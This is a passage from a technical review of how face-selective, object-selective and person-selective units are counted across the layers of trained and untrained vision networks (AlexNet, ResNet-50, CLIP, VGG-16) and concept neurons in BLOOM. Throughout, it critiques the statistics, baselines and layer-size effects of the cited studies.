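The share of each layer's units that are selective for faces rises all the way to Conv5, but the number of face units peaks in Conv4, and even Conv3 has more than Conv5. Baek and colleagues write that the number of face units increased through the hierarchy, although with these layer sizes only the share did.

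Share is the chance that a unit picked at random from a layer is face-selective, while the count shows where most of the face units are. The two measures rank the layers differently here because Conv4 has 384 kernels and Conv5 has 256, a choice AlexNet's designers made for reasons unrelated to faces. Share is usually better for comparing layers of different sizes, but a paper should also give the layer sizes so readers can work out the counts. The problem mostly disappears in language models such as Llama-2-7B, where every layer has the same number of MLP neurons.

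Conv5's lead over Conv4 is also small, at 0.045 percentage points. The standard deviation across networks is 0.146 points for Conv5 and 0.103 for Conv4. If the two layers vary independently and roughly normally, Conv4 would have the larger share in about 40% of networks, so a researcher who tested only one network could easily have reported a peak there. The tenfold jump between Conv2 and Conv3 is much more reliable, so the profile is better described as a step followed by a near-plateau than as a steady rise.

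### How many units pass by chance

A two-sided test at p < 0.001 flags 0.1% of units that have no preference, and half of those will appear to prefer faces, so the nominal chance level is 0.05%. The share of face-selective units is at least ten times that level in Conv3, Conv4 and Conv5, roughly equal to it in Conv2, and only about a sixth of it in Conv1.

A share this far below chance suggests that 0.05% is the wrong baseline, possibly because of the selection rule. Baek and colleagues required a higher response to faces than to images in "any non-face class". If they pooled all non-face images into one group, 0.05% is the right baseline. But if a unit had to respond more to faces than to each of the five other classes in separate tests, only about one in three million units with no preference would pass, and even Conv1's share would be far above chance.

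Matching the images may also have made the class averages in Conv1 differ less than those of groups drawn at random, because Conv1 units respond to simple local features such as edges and contrast, and the team had equalised contrast and brightness across the classes. A rank-sum test can also be too strict for units that output zero for many images, because those zeros are tied.

Shuffling the labels gives a better baseline. The researcher keeps the recorded activations, randomly reassigns labels such as "face" and "hand" to the images, reruns the whole selection, and counts the units that pass in each layer. Repeating this a thousand times shows how many units pass by chance. The researcher doesn't need to derive the chance level from theory, because the ties, the number of images and the selection rule are the same as in the real search.

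Each shuffle has to be the same for every unit in the network, so that units that respond alike pass or fail together, as they do in the real data. The researcher can then see how often a large group passes by chance, whereas the nominal rate gives only the average number that pass. Baek and colleagues shuffled responses to judge how selective the face units were and how well those units detected faces, but not to test the number of face units in each layer. Readers can compare those counts only with the nominal rate.

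Shuffling the labels does not rule out confounds, and neither does splitting the images at random. If the faces are the only ovals in the image set, a unit that responds to ovals will pass with the real labels and fail with shuffled ones.

### Units that share a filter

In Conv5, 169 units share each kernel. Neighbouring units with the same kernel have receptive fields 163 pixels wide and 16 pixels apart, so about 90% of one field lies inside the next. If one unit passes the selectivity test, its neighbour has a good chance of passing too. Baek and colleagues found that no single kernel produced most of the face units, but units that share a kernel are still not independent findings.

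The spread between networks gives an idea of how much this matters. If every unit in Conv5 had an independent 0.579% chance of being face-selective, the standard deviation of the count would be

√(43,264 × 0.00579 × 0.99421) ≈ 16.

The actual standard deviation was 63, about four times as large. That makes the variance about 16 times as large, so the count is about as unstable as it would be in a layer of 2,700 independent units. Some of the extra spread may come from differences between whole networks rather than from neighbouring units, but either way the right sample size is the number of networks. The study used 100, which is a strong sample. Its p-values for individual units are less reliable. For example, the p-value for how well single face units detect faces is 3 × 10⁻¹²¹, but it was calculated as if the 465 units were independent observations.

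### Whether the units respond to faces

Baek and colleagues ran several checks on those 465 units, which appear to come from a single network. Some of the checks are more informative than others.

The units responded much more to intact faces than to two kinds of control image that keep the local detail of a face but destroy its layout: scrambled faces, and "texforms", which preserve the statistics of a face's texture. The comparison with scrambled faces is a weak test, because they were one of the classes used to select the units. The texforms were new, so they are better evidence. Neither kind of control drew a stronger response than ordinary objects did, though one would expect a stronger response if an eye or a patch of skin were enough to activate the units.

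The units also responded more strongly to new faces than to non-face images. This held for each of four sets: 50 of the faces the team had held back, 16 from earlier monkey experiments, 50 from a large face database and 50 computer-generated ones. However, the team describes no new non-face images for this comparison, so differences in style between the collections could account for some of the gap.

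To find the pattern each unit responds to most strongly, researchers showed the network 2,500 images of bright and dark blobs at random positions, summed the images, weighting each by the unit's response, and repeated the process 100 times. For face units, the result looked like a blurred face. These units also responded less to upside-down faces. Both findings suggest that a face unit in a random network is a rough template of light and dark patches that happens to resemble the average face.

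The comparison with monkeys is weaker than the team's conclusion suggests. The team compared the units' face-selectivity index with that of 158 neurons from monkey face regions and concluded that the two were comparable. (The index divides by the pooled standard deviation, so it is the same as d′.) A rank-sum test found no significant difference (p = 0.077), but a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the whole shape of two distributions, found that the distributions differ (p = 0.00025).

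For the last check, face detection, the team trained a classifier on the units' responses to some of the held-back images and tested it on the rest. The classifier beat chance with a single face unit, but not with a single unselective unit. With all 465 face units, it did nearly as well as with the entire layer of 43,264. This is impressive for a network with random weights, although the classifier did learn from labelled faces. A classifier that used only the units selective for other classes did about as well, so the face units are sufficient but not necessary for detecting faces in this set.

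### Units for horns, gazanias and toilets

The same network had 772 units selective for horns, compared with 465 for faces, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. When Baek and colleagues tested random networks on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found selective units for 39 classes, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose images produced more similar responses in Conv5 tended to have more selective units (r = 0.59). The team suggests that objects with a simple, distinctive layout are easier for random weights to pick out.

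In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022) showed 20 untrained AlexNets images of nine household objects. On average, Conv5 had 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six categories, which included beds and tables, averaged 32 units each. The number of object-selective units increased with depth, much as the share of face-selective units had.

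Untrained networks can pass a selectivity test for toilets without being specialised for them. Passing the test for faces is therefore no evidence that a network is specialised for faces, even when the share of selective units is ten times the nominal chance level. Nor is a profile that rises with depth. The experiments do show that random weights in several layers are enough to produce units that prefer faces, and that this preference carries over to faces not used to identify the units. Baek and colleagues suggest that something similar could give newborn animals a crude sensitivity to faces, which experience then refines. They add that their result does not mean adult face neurons are innate.

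### The same networks after training

Baek and colleagues then trained networks on three sets of images and searched for face units again. The untrained networks had 4,267 face units between them. Networks trained on ImageNet had 3,561, those trained on ImageNet plus a class of faces had 3,585, and those trained on 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces had 2,452.

These seem to be totals for ten networks in each group. If so, the untrained average is about 427, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 250 in the main count. The selection rule may have differed between the two analyses. The comparison between trained and untrained networks is still useful if the rule was the same for all four groups.

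On these figures, training reduced the number of face units even when the training images included faces. When the team added a class of faces, the remaining units became more selective on average and the networks became better at detecting faces. After training on ordinary ImageNet, average selectivity fell. The team thinks training on faces sharpens the strongly tuned units and eliminates the weakly tuned ones.

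The networks had more face units before training than after training on ImageNet, when each had about 356. Someone who looked only at the trained networks might well have concluded that training had created these units.

### An untrained language model

In language models, the untrained profile looks quite different. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, studied BLOOM-560M, a 24-layer multilingual model whose developers released copies saved at several stages of training. They looked for neurons that respond to concepts such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they collected at least 100 sentences containing a word with that meaning and 1,000 sentences about other things, then translated them all into the model's other languages. They took each MLP neuron's highest activation in a sentence, scored the neuron by average precision,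 and recorded the layers of the 500 highest-scoring neurons.

In the model with random weights, the first layer had the largest share of these neurons. Riemenschneider and Frank point out that an untrained model can identify a concept only by the words that sentences about it share. Most English sentences about earthquakes contain the word "earthquake", and some neurons with random weights will happen to respond strongly to that word.

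After 1,000 training steps the first layer's lead had grown. By step 100,000 the profile was very different. The early layers still had a concentration of concept neurons, but beyond them the share fell to a minimum at layer 10, rose to two later peaks and was low again in the last layer. This profile hardly changed in the remaining 300,000 steps, and the larger BLOOM-7B1 showed the same trends.

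Because the early concentration was there before training, it might still be due to word matching. The translated sentences can test this, since a neuron that responds to the concept of an earthquake should also score well in Spanish and Chinese, but one that responds to the English word should not. In the trained model, the overlap between languages was greatest in layers 10 to 17, with little in the early layers. This supports the word-matching explanation for the early layers and suggests that neurons in the middle layers are closer to representing meaning.

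Unlike the AlexNet count, this search always selected 500 neurons, so the untrained network's profile doesn't show whether any of them is a good concept detector.

### Reading a trained profile against an untrained one

Anyone who reports a layer profile for a trained network should therefore run the same search, with the same inputs, score and threshold, on the same architecture with random weights, and publish both profiles. More than one random network is needed, because the standard deviation of the Conv5 count was a quarter of its mean. The exact scale of the random weights seems to matter less. When Baek and colleagues varied it from 5% to 200% of the standard value, the number of face units stayed about the same. Using more than one score is also worthwhile, because Lado and Dobs found that scores agree less well in untrained networks.

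The difference between the trained and untrained profiles is better evidence of what training did than the trained profile alone. But training can remove weakly selective units while sharpening others, so a fall in the count does not mean that the network has become worse at recognising faces. The comparison should therefore include the strength of selectivity as well as the number of units.

This control matters because two of the three published claims about depth resemble the untrained profiles. Studies of trained networks report face units in the middle and late layers, where randomly initialized AlexNets also have them. Studies also report neurons for named people in the early layers of language models, and an untrained BLOOM has its highest concentration of concept neurons in the first layer. The third claim, that relation neurons are in the middle layers, does not fit the untrained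 profile, but Riemenschneider and Frank tested only the meanings of single words.

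## Faces in trained vision networks

Untrained AlexNets already have face units in their later layers, so we learn little just from finding such units there in a trained network. It is more useful to measure how many more the trained network has, how strongly they prefer faces, and whether their share keeps rising to the end of the network. In one of the fullest counts, Lu and Wang compared an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with CLIP's ResNet-50, recording both at 17 points just after a nonlinearity.

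Each network was tested on 240 images, 40 each of faces, bodies, scenes, words, scrambled scenes and scrambled words. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other five categories in separate t-tests (p < 0.05). The table gives the share of selective units in the last convolutional layer.

| Preferred category | ResNet-50 | CLIP's ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
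| Faces | 2.20% | 3.78% |
| Bodies | 1.80% | 2.50% |
| Scenes | 0.81% | 5.98% |
| Words | 1.34% | 2.69% |

CLIP's share of face units was also higher across the layers, and it held up better in the later ones, where ResNet's fell.

ResNet had fewer face units, but they were more sharply tuned. Lu and Wang measured tuning with an index that has the same formula as FSI, and ResNet scored well above CLIP in many layers, with exceptionally high values for faces. Both findings can hold because a t-test can select a unit with a small but steady preference, whereas the index drops if the unit also responds to other things. However, ResNet's index may instead be high because its units output zero for most images. Gale and colleagues found that this raises such an index in AlexNet, and Lu and Wang don't report how often units in either network output zero.

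### How far to trust the 2.20%

Lu and Wang did not correct for the number of units they tested, but few units would qualify as selective by chance, because each has to pass five comparisons at once. With 40 images per category, about one in 2,800 units with no preference (0.04%) would pass all five, assuming normally distributed responses and two-sided tests. ResNet's 2.20% is more than 50 times that.

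Units that respond to people in general are a more serious source of false positives. A unit that responds equally to faces and bodies, and weakly to everything else, passes four of the tests easily and has a 2.5% chance of passing the fifth by luck. If 20% of a layer's units were like that, 0.5% of the layer would pass as face units, nearly a quarter of the 2.20%.

The image set has gaps too, since it contains no ordinary objects such as cars or tools and no scrambled faces.

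Lu and Wang also left out untrained networks, arguing that they are a poor model of the infant brain, which has structured connections at birth. That may well be right, but the count needs an untrained baseline either way.

As in AlexNet, the shares don't account for differences in layer size. For an image 224 pixels wide, each block in ResNet-50's first module outputs 802,816 numbers, and this count halves with each module, to 100,352 in the last. The 2.20% in the last module is therefore about 2,200 units, which would be a share of 0.28% in the first.

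Lu and Wang attribute the differences between the two networks to language, but their comparison can't isolate its effect. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, while ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs. The web pictures probably also show a much wider range of people and places. CLIP's ResNet-50 also has a modified first stage and a different final pooling step. A cleaner test would be to train one architecture on one set of pictures, with and without the captions.

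Lu and Wang also tested whether face units in different layers represent faces similarly. For each layer, they measured how differently the face units responded to the two images in each of all 780 pairs of face images, then correlated these differences between layers. The correlations were higher in CLIP than in ResNet, particularly in CLIP's later layers, which suggests that ResNet's representation of faces keeps changing across layers while CLIP's stabilizes earlier. Some of the gap could be noise, since CLIP generally had more face units per layer, which made its measurements steadier.

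### Units that prefer both faces and bodies

Van Dyck and Dobs (2025), in *Deep Neural Networks Provide Insights into Distinct and Shared Selectivity*, put units that respond to both faces and bodies in a separate category. They used an AlexNet trained to recognise objects in Ecoset, an image collection meant to be closer to what people see in daily life. They ran the same kind of pairwise t-tests as Lu and Wang on responses to the fLoc images, but corrected for the false discovery rate. A unit counted as mixed if it responded more strongly to both faces and bodies than to everything else.

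Face units made up at most about 12% of a layer, and body units and mixed units at most about 2% each. On a second set of 300 images, the units kept their preferences but formed a continuum from faces to bodies instead of three separate groups. The boundary between face units and mixed units therefore depends partly on the threshold. This choice hardly affects the count of face units, because relabelling every mixed unit as a face unit would raise the peak only to about 14%.

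The gap between 12% here and 2.20% in ResNet-50 is harder to interpret. The 12% is the highest share in any layer, while the 2.20% is the share in one particular layer. The number of images probably matters as well. To pass a single t-test at p < 0.05, a unit needs a d′ of about 0.45 with 40 images per category, but only 0.16 with 288, as in one version of fLoc. Correcting for the false discovery rate raises the 0.16 to only about 0.23 if a tenth of the units pass. So a study with a large localiser will count many weakly selective units that Lu and Wang would have missed.

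van Dyck and Dobs then trained classifiers to tell 100 people apart, using equal numbers of face, body, mixed and unselective units from each layer. In the middle and late layers, face units and mixed units did better than the other two kinds. This is the comparison with unselected units that Lado and Dobs left out. van Dyck and Dobs report no such advantage for the early layers, so face units there may pass the statistical test without carrying much information about whose face it is.

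Face units from the network's first fully connected layer also helped to predict activity in human face regions, beyond what the other kinds of unit predicted. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, nevertheless report systematic differences between selectivity in networks and in the human brain.

### Why d′ rises with depth in one study and not in another

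In van Dyck and Dobs's AlexNet, the d′ of selective units increased from layer to layer. Lado and Dobs used d′ to count face units in a VGG-16 and found no clear rise in the count with depth.

The main reason is probably that the two studies plotted different things. Van Dyck and Dobs plotted how selective the units that passed the t-tests were, while Lado and Dobs plotted how many of a layer's units had a d′ above 0.65. For example, if an early layer has 100 units with a d′ of 0.7, a later layer of the same size has 50 units with a d′ of 1.4, and all other units are unselective, the average d′ of the selective units doubles while their number halves.

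Selecting units by significance can itself create a trend in average d′ across layers. The usual false-discovery correction sets a looser threshold when many units pass, which lets in weaker ones. If van Dyck and Dobs corrected each layer separately, this should have lowered the average d′ in the layers with the most face units, so the correction is unlikely to explain a d′ that rises with the share of face units.

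The networks also differed, since the VGG-16 had learned to recognise individual faces as well as objects, which could strengthen face units earlier in the network. Counting kernels instead of single units may further flatten the rise in d′ across layers, because kernels in early layers combine far more positions and so probably gain most in d′. Comparisons of d′ across papers also depend on whether the average covers a whole layer or only the units that passed a test.

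### Training on faces and objects together

When networks are trained on object photographs, faces appear only incidentally. Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, instead trained a single VGG-16 both to name 1,714 people and to sort objects into 423 categories. Its architecture did not separate the two tasks, but the trained network relied on largely different kernels for each. Dobs and colleagues found similar segregation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories.

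The separation was especially clear in the last of the 13 convolutional layers. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, returned to this network and took the 20% of kernels in that layer whose removal most impaired each task, which is about 102 of 512. Switching off the face kernels cut accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. Switching off the object kernels cut accuracy on objects from 52.34% to 21.19%. (Miao and Dobs give the drop for faces as 59.8 points, although the two accuracies are 62 points apart.)

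These kernels are "face-specific" in a different sense from the units in localiser studies, because the researchers chose them by how much damage removing them does. Lado and Dobs found only a weak relation between that damage and how selectively a kernel responds. The remaining kernels must also carry a good deal of information about faces, because 30% accuracy is still hundreds of times the chance level for 1,714 people.

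Miao and Dobs also retrained the network with its face kernels kept off, and its accuracy on faces recovered fully. They didn't check whether other kernels became face-selective during retraining, so the recovery might depend on new face-selective kernels or on information spread across the layer. The 12 earlier convolutional layers were intact throughout, which presumably made recovery easier.

### Training without faces

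ImageNet has no class for faces, but many of its photographs contain them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture with a human or primate face, along with cartoons and artefacts that looked like faces. They then dropped the classes with too few pictures left. This reduced the training set from 1,281,167 pictures in 1,000 classes to 662,619 pictures in 736 classes.

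The researchers trained an AlexNet on the remaining pictures and compared it with an AlexNet already trained on all of ImageNet. They averaged each channel's response over its positions and counted the channel as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to any of 204 other categories, with a significant margin over the runner-up. This rule is much stricter than the pairwise tests above because the response to faces must exceed the response to many more categories.

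| | Trained with faces | Trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face channels in Conv5, out of 256 | 4 | 2 |
| Response to faces ÷ response to the runner-up | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Accuracy at telling faces from objects | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

Five more face-deprived networks had one or two face channels each, so the result for deprived networks is fairly stable. Only one network had normal training, so it is unclear whether four channels is typical. The difference in strength is more convincing than the difference in number. The normal network's face channels also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones, an effect that Xu and colleagues could not detect in the deprived network.

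When both networks were given a new classifier trained on labelled faces, the deprived network was slightly better at telling people apart, even though its face channels were much weaker. Xu and colleagues suggest that experience with faces makes a network's responses to different faces more similar, so a face becomes easier to distinguish from an object but harder to distinguish from another face. Strong face selectivity is therefore a poor guide to how well a network recognises individuals.

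When Xu and colleagues removed faces from the training set, they also removed almost half of the pictures and a quarter of the classes. Some of the lost selectivity could come from having fewer pictures and classes, and they describe no network trained on a random half of ImageNet to rule that out. Baek and colleagues found fewer face units after training without recognisable faces, but some of that drop could have a similar cause because they also removed classes.

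In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) took five networks trained on objects, froze all the weights except those of the final layer, and trained that layer to tell faces from objects. In all five networks, 10–20% of the units feeding into the final layer had activations that correlated with correct classification of faces (p < 0.05), and another 20–30% had activations that correlated with correct classification of objects. Fewer than 10% had activations that correlated with both.

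The preference for faces in these units must have come from training on objects. Zhao and colleagues write that the networks developed the face units during the retraining, but they can't have, because the retraining changed only a later layer and so left the units' response to any given picture the same. It did affect which units correlated with the network's answers.

That training may have included faces. Zhao and colleagues say that ImageNet's faces were blurred, but the blurred version dates from 2021, and the standard PyTorch weights for older networks such as VGG were trained on the original photographs. Xu and colleagues used PyTorch's pretrained AlexNet as their example of a network with experience of faces.

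A second experiment avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues trained the five networks on Caltech-256, a smaller set of object photographs, after removing the pictures of people and, in one condition, the pictures of animals as well. Face units still appeared. The paper reports that their share did not depend on whether the training set included animals, and gives the same test result for all five networks, χ² = 6.0 and p = 0.20. The test always gives this result if one enters three different percentages from each condition as category labels, whatever the percentages are. If the percentages were entered this way, the result is not evidence that the shares were equal.

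### Training without labels

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) kept the faces in ImageNet but trained an AlexNet on it without labels, so training never indicated which pictures belong together. They used Barlow Twins, a method that makes two distorted versions of each picture and has the network turn each version into a long list of numbers. Let C_ij be the correlation, across a batch of pictures, between the i-th number for one version and the j-th number for the other. Training pushes every C_ii towards 1, so that the list stays the same when the picture is distorted, and every other entry towards 0, so that no two numbers in the list carry the same information.

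Prince and colleagues searched every layer with 288 fLoc images per category, using pairwise t-tests with a false-discovery correction and counting each image position separately. They found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Both the total share of selective units and the strength of their selectivity tended to rise with depth (rank correlations with layer number of 0.81 and 0.92, respectively). Labels are not needed to produce these units, though an AlexNet trained with labels also had them for all four categories.

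The team also tried a second rule, which required a unit to respond at least twice as strongly to its preferred category as to each of the others. This rule selected fewer units than the t-tests in some layers and more in others, so the number of selective units varied across layers differently under the two rules.

Prince and colleagues tested an untrained network as a baseline, which Lu and Wang did not. In the first fully connected layer of an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of the units were selective for one of the four categories, compared with 35.7% after training. This is a reason for caution about van Dyck and Dobs's 12%, since a large localiser can flag many units even in an untrained network. The untrained units' selectivity was about half as strong, with a mean t of 6.6 instead of 13.4, and it did not carry over to a second set of images.

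Baek and colleagues found that the preferences of untrained face units carried over to new pictures, but Prince and colleagues used a harder test. They replaced the pictures in every category, not only the faces, switched from greyscale to colour and used a wider variety of objects. Their result suggests that the preferences of untrained units depend heavily on the style of the pictures. The two teams also disagree about whether training raises or lowers the number of selective units, although they counted different units. Baek and colleagues found fewer face units in the last convolutional layer after training, while Prince and colleagues found more units for four categories combined in the next layer.

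To test what the face units contribute, Prince and colleagues added a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and then switched off all the face units in seven layers at once. They used half of the test pictures to find the ten classes whose accuracy fell most and the other half to measure the drop, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five guesses. Accuracy on those ten classes fell by 53.2 points. Switching off the scene units instead raised it by 2.4 points. Switching off random sets of the same number of units did not produce this pattern.

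The most impaired classes included several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, which people often photograph with someone in them. These units evidently do more than detect human faces.

In a further test, the team switched off the face units in the first five layers and recorded the responses of the sixth. Its response to faces fell sharply relative to its response to other categories. Face units in later layers therefore depend partly on those in earlier layers, so the counts of face units in successive layers are not independent evidence.

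Training a network only on faces did not produce a better match to the human brain. Prince and colleagues trained another AlexNet to tell 3,372 people apart and used it to predict how strongly a human face region would respond to 515 photographs. Its predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the face units of the network trained without labels. However, the photographs showed many kinds of things, and a test with many different faces might favour the face-trained network.

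### Vision transformers and topographic networks

All the layer profiles so far come from convolutional networks. Lu and Wang chose this type because they considered it closer to human vision than a vision transformer is. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, with a residual stream for each patch.

The number of face-selective coordinates in a vision transformer's residual stream has no fixed meaning, a problem that convolutional networks don't have. Rotating the stream's coordinates and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it could make every coordinate respond to something different without changing the model's output. The hidden units of the MLP are safer to count because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately, so a rotation there would change what the model computes.

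*IRIS* (2026) deals with this problem for a simpler property, the orientation of stripes, by measuring selectivity under three different definitions of a unit. It also has a convenient way to compare models of different depths. It takes nine relative depths d from 0 to 1 and, in a model with L blocks, measures block

round(d(L − 1)),

counting from zero. A relative depth of 0.25 is then block 3 in a model with 12 blocks and block 6 in a model with 24. A study of face units could use the same scheme.

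In topographic networks, each unit has a position on a simulated sheet of cortex, and training penalises the network when neighbouring units respond differently. Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2025) built such networks in *TDSNNs* from spiking units, which send pulses over time instead of a single number. Using the fLoc images, they found that last-layer units with similar category preferences formed larger patches than they did in networks trained without the penalty.

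This provides little evidence about where face units are most common. Zhou and colleagues looked for stripe orientation in an early layer and for categories in the last one, following the order of areas in the visual cortex. Their result therefore can't show whether the last layer has more face units than the layers before it. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) found a patch of 339 face units in a model's vision encoder, with a modest d′ of 0.36, but it too reports a location on the sheet, not a count by layer.

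### Disagreement about the last layers

In most full profiles of trained convolutional networks, face units are rare in the first layers, and their share grows through the middle ones. The main exception is Lado and Dobs's VGG-16, where three of the four scores showed no clear rise.

Findings agree less about the late layers, where the share of face-selective units falls in Lu and Wang's ResNet-50 but not in CLIP. Prince and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.81, but this doesn't establish that the share keeps rising to the end. They measured each layer before and after its nonlinearity, which would make 14 stages for AlexNet's five convolutional and first two fully connected layers. A share that rose for 12 stages and then fell to about its level at the seventh would still give a correlation of 0.84.

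"Last layer" also means different things in different networks. Lu and Wang stopped at the end of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, but AlexNet's convolutional layers are followed by fully connected ones, where every unit can receive information from the whole image.

The task a network is trained to do may matter more. The final layers of an ImageNet classifier have to separate 1,000 classes, none of which is "face". CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions that often mention people, and Dobs and colleagues trained their network to identify individuals. These differences could explain a late decline that occurs only in the ImageNet classifier. Testing this would require changing the task while keeping the architecture, pictures and counting rule the same, which none of these comparisons does.

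## Particular people in vision and image-and-text models

A network can have many face units but none that respond to one particular person. In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) searched every layer of a VGG-16 trained for face recognition, looking for units that distinguish between people. They showed the network ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities. It had been trained on 23 of these people, but the results were similar when the team left those 23 out.

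### What counts as responding to a person

A unit counted as identity-selective if its responses differed between people by more than the differences between photographs of the same person would explain (one-way ANOVA, p < 0.01). It "encoded" a person if its response to that person was two standard deviations above its average over everyone. Single-identity units encoded one person, and multiple-identity units encoded several.

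Every layer had identity-selective units. Their share was already high in the early layers, where face units are usually rare, and higher still in the later ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early units pick up simple features such as contrast, wrinkles or colourful make-up. That is plausible, because a unit passes the ANOVA if its responses differ between people for any reason. A unit that responds to a dark patch near the top of the picture would pass if some of the celebrities usually have dark hair there. The early-layer count is therefore weak evidence of where the network recognises anyone. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether an untrained network would have such units, so the profile has no baseline.

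A unit can meet the rule for encoding a person even when nobody stands apart from the rest. If a unit's average responses to the 50 people follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people, or 1.1 out of 50, will be at least two standard deviations above the mean. Roughly 37% of such units would count as single-identity and 32% as multiple-identity. The rule also limits how many people a unit can encode. At most a fifth of any set of numbers can be that far above their mean, so no unit can encode more than ten of the 50. If half the celebrities were women, a unit that responded equally to all the women and to none of the men would count as encoding nobody.

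Wang and colleagues found that multiple-identity units became more common in the later layers and that each encoded more people, though the caution above applies to this result.

To test what information the units carry, the team trained classifiers to name the person in a picture from the activations in each layer. Classifiers using identity-selective units could distinguish 50 new celebrities and, less accurately, the people in cartoon, two-tone and upside-down versions of the original photographs. Units that had failed the ANOVA did not help in any of these tests. For the original photographs, that result is nearly circular, because the team had set those units aside for not distinguishing the people in them, but the result for new celebrities is real evidence.

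The most useful test for locating identity used caricatures of celebrities. Identity-selective units in later layers still distinguished the people, but those in early layers no longer did, which fits the idea that the early units respond to details of the picture. However, the test seems to have used a newly trained classifier for each set of pictures. A unit that responds most to Hugh Jackman in photographs might respond most to someone else in caricatures and still help the classifier, so the test doesn't show that any single unit responds most to the same person across styles.

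Accuracy was also similar across the last five layers, although their shares of identity-selective units differed greatly, so a layer with fewer such units doesn't necessarily hold less information about who is in the picture.

Switching off all the single-identity units did about as much harm as switching off a random 10% of the network's units, and switching off all the multiple-identity units did less. Switching off both groups did about as much harm as switching off a random 30%. By this measure, the identity units matter more than other units only if the two groups together make up less than about 30% of the network.

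### People who look alike

Wang and colleagues then asked what the people encoded by a single unit have in common. They used t-SNE to draw a two-dimensional map for a layer, in which faces that produce similar activations lie close together. In the map for FC6, the first fully connected layer, one direction roughly separated men from women, and darker-skinned faces clustered in one corner. For each unit, the team looked for a region of the map where activation was higher than after they shuffled the faces.

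In FC6, 24.9% of multiple-identity units encoded people who were neighbours on the map, as did 36.5% in FC7, the next layer. The team calls this region-based feature coding. Each of these units covered about 5–6% of the map, so it is better described as responding to a certain look than to a list of individuals, and a stranger with the right features should activate it too. The other multiple-identity units encoded people scattered over the map. Some of these units may not encode a real group, because people can easily pass the two-standard-deviation rule by chance.

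The same team, which had earlier reported region-based coding in human neurons, compared the network with 667 neurons from the amygdala and hippocampus of epilepsy patients who saw the same 500 photographs. Of these neurons, 76 (11.4%) responded differently to different people. From the fourth pooling stage onwards, the network had a larger share of single-identity units than the human sample. Its share of multiple-identity units was larger than the human sample's in the three fully connected layers and smaller everywhere else.

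Wang and colleagues think the network's shares are higher because it only recognises faces, while these brain regions do many other things. Another likely reason is that a neuron's firing varies from moment to moment, unlike the network's responses. The patients saw each photograph only once, so a real preference can easily fail to reach statistical significance.

Comparing whole populations avoids some of this. The team measured how differently human neurons responded to the two people in each pair, did the same for each layer of the network, and correlated the two sets of differences. The match with human neurons grew towards the output layer and peaked there. Recordings from a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an earlier stage of visual processing, matched the middle and later layers best and the final ones less well. This supports a rough correspondence between the order of the network's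 layers and the order of processing stages in the brain, and it doesn't depend on any single unit responding to one person.

### Person neurons in CLIP

Face-recognition networks identify people only by their faces, whereas CLIP was trained on captioned pictures. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports units in CLIP's image network that respond to a person in photographs, in drawings and in pictures of the person's written name. The researchers focused on RN50-x4, a mid-sized version of CLIP built on an enlarged ResNet-50, and searched its last convolutional layer. They put the number of channels in this layer at about 2,560 and counted each one as a neuron.

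The first example OpenAI's researchers found was a "Spider-Man" neuron, which responds to photographs of someone in the costume, comic-book drawings and the printed word "spider". They compare it to the Halle Berry cell. The name slightly overstates the neuron's selectivity, since it also responds to ordinary spiders.

For contrast, Goh and colleagues show a unit from InceptionV1, an earlier image classifier. It responds to photographs of people's faces in general, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The comparison illustrates the difference well but doesn't explain it, because InceptionV1 was trained without captions and also differs from CLIP in its architecture and training pictures. One hand-picked unit from each network also can't show what is typical of either.

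### How Goh and colleagues measured them

The researchers began with the images that activated each unit most strongly. They also used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. If a unit responds to both a face and a word, this can produce a jumble of the two, so they added a term that steers the image towards a chosen theme, such as faces or text. Finally, they made images of written English words and noted which words activated each unit most.

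These methods all focus on a unit's strongest responses, which can mislead, as happened with Gale and colleagues' butterfly unit. The team therefore sampled images from the whole range of activation for a few neurons. They divided the range into equal steps, took a fixed number of images from each, and had a person sort the images into categories without seeing the activations. They labelled about 650 images for the Donald Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations from zero were related to Trump.

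That figure measures precision. Goh and colleagues point out that their plots don't show recall, the share of all Trump pictures that activate the neuron strongly. Most Trump pictures could still activate it only weakly, because far more images fall near zero activation than above 30.

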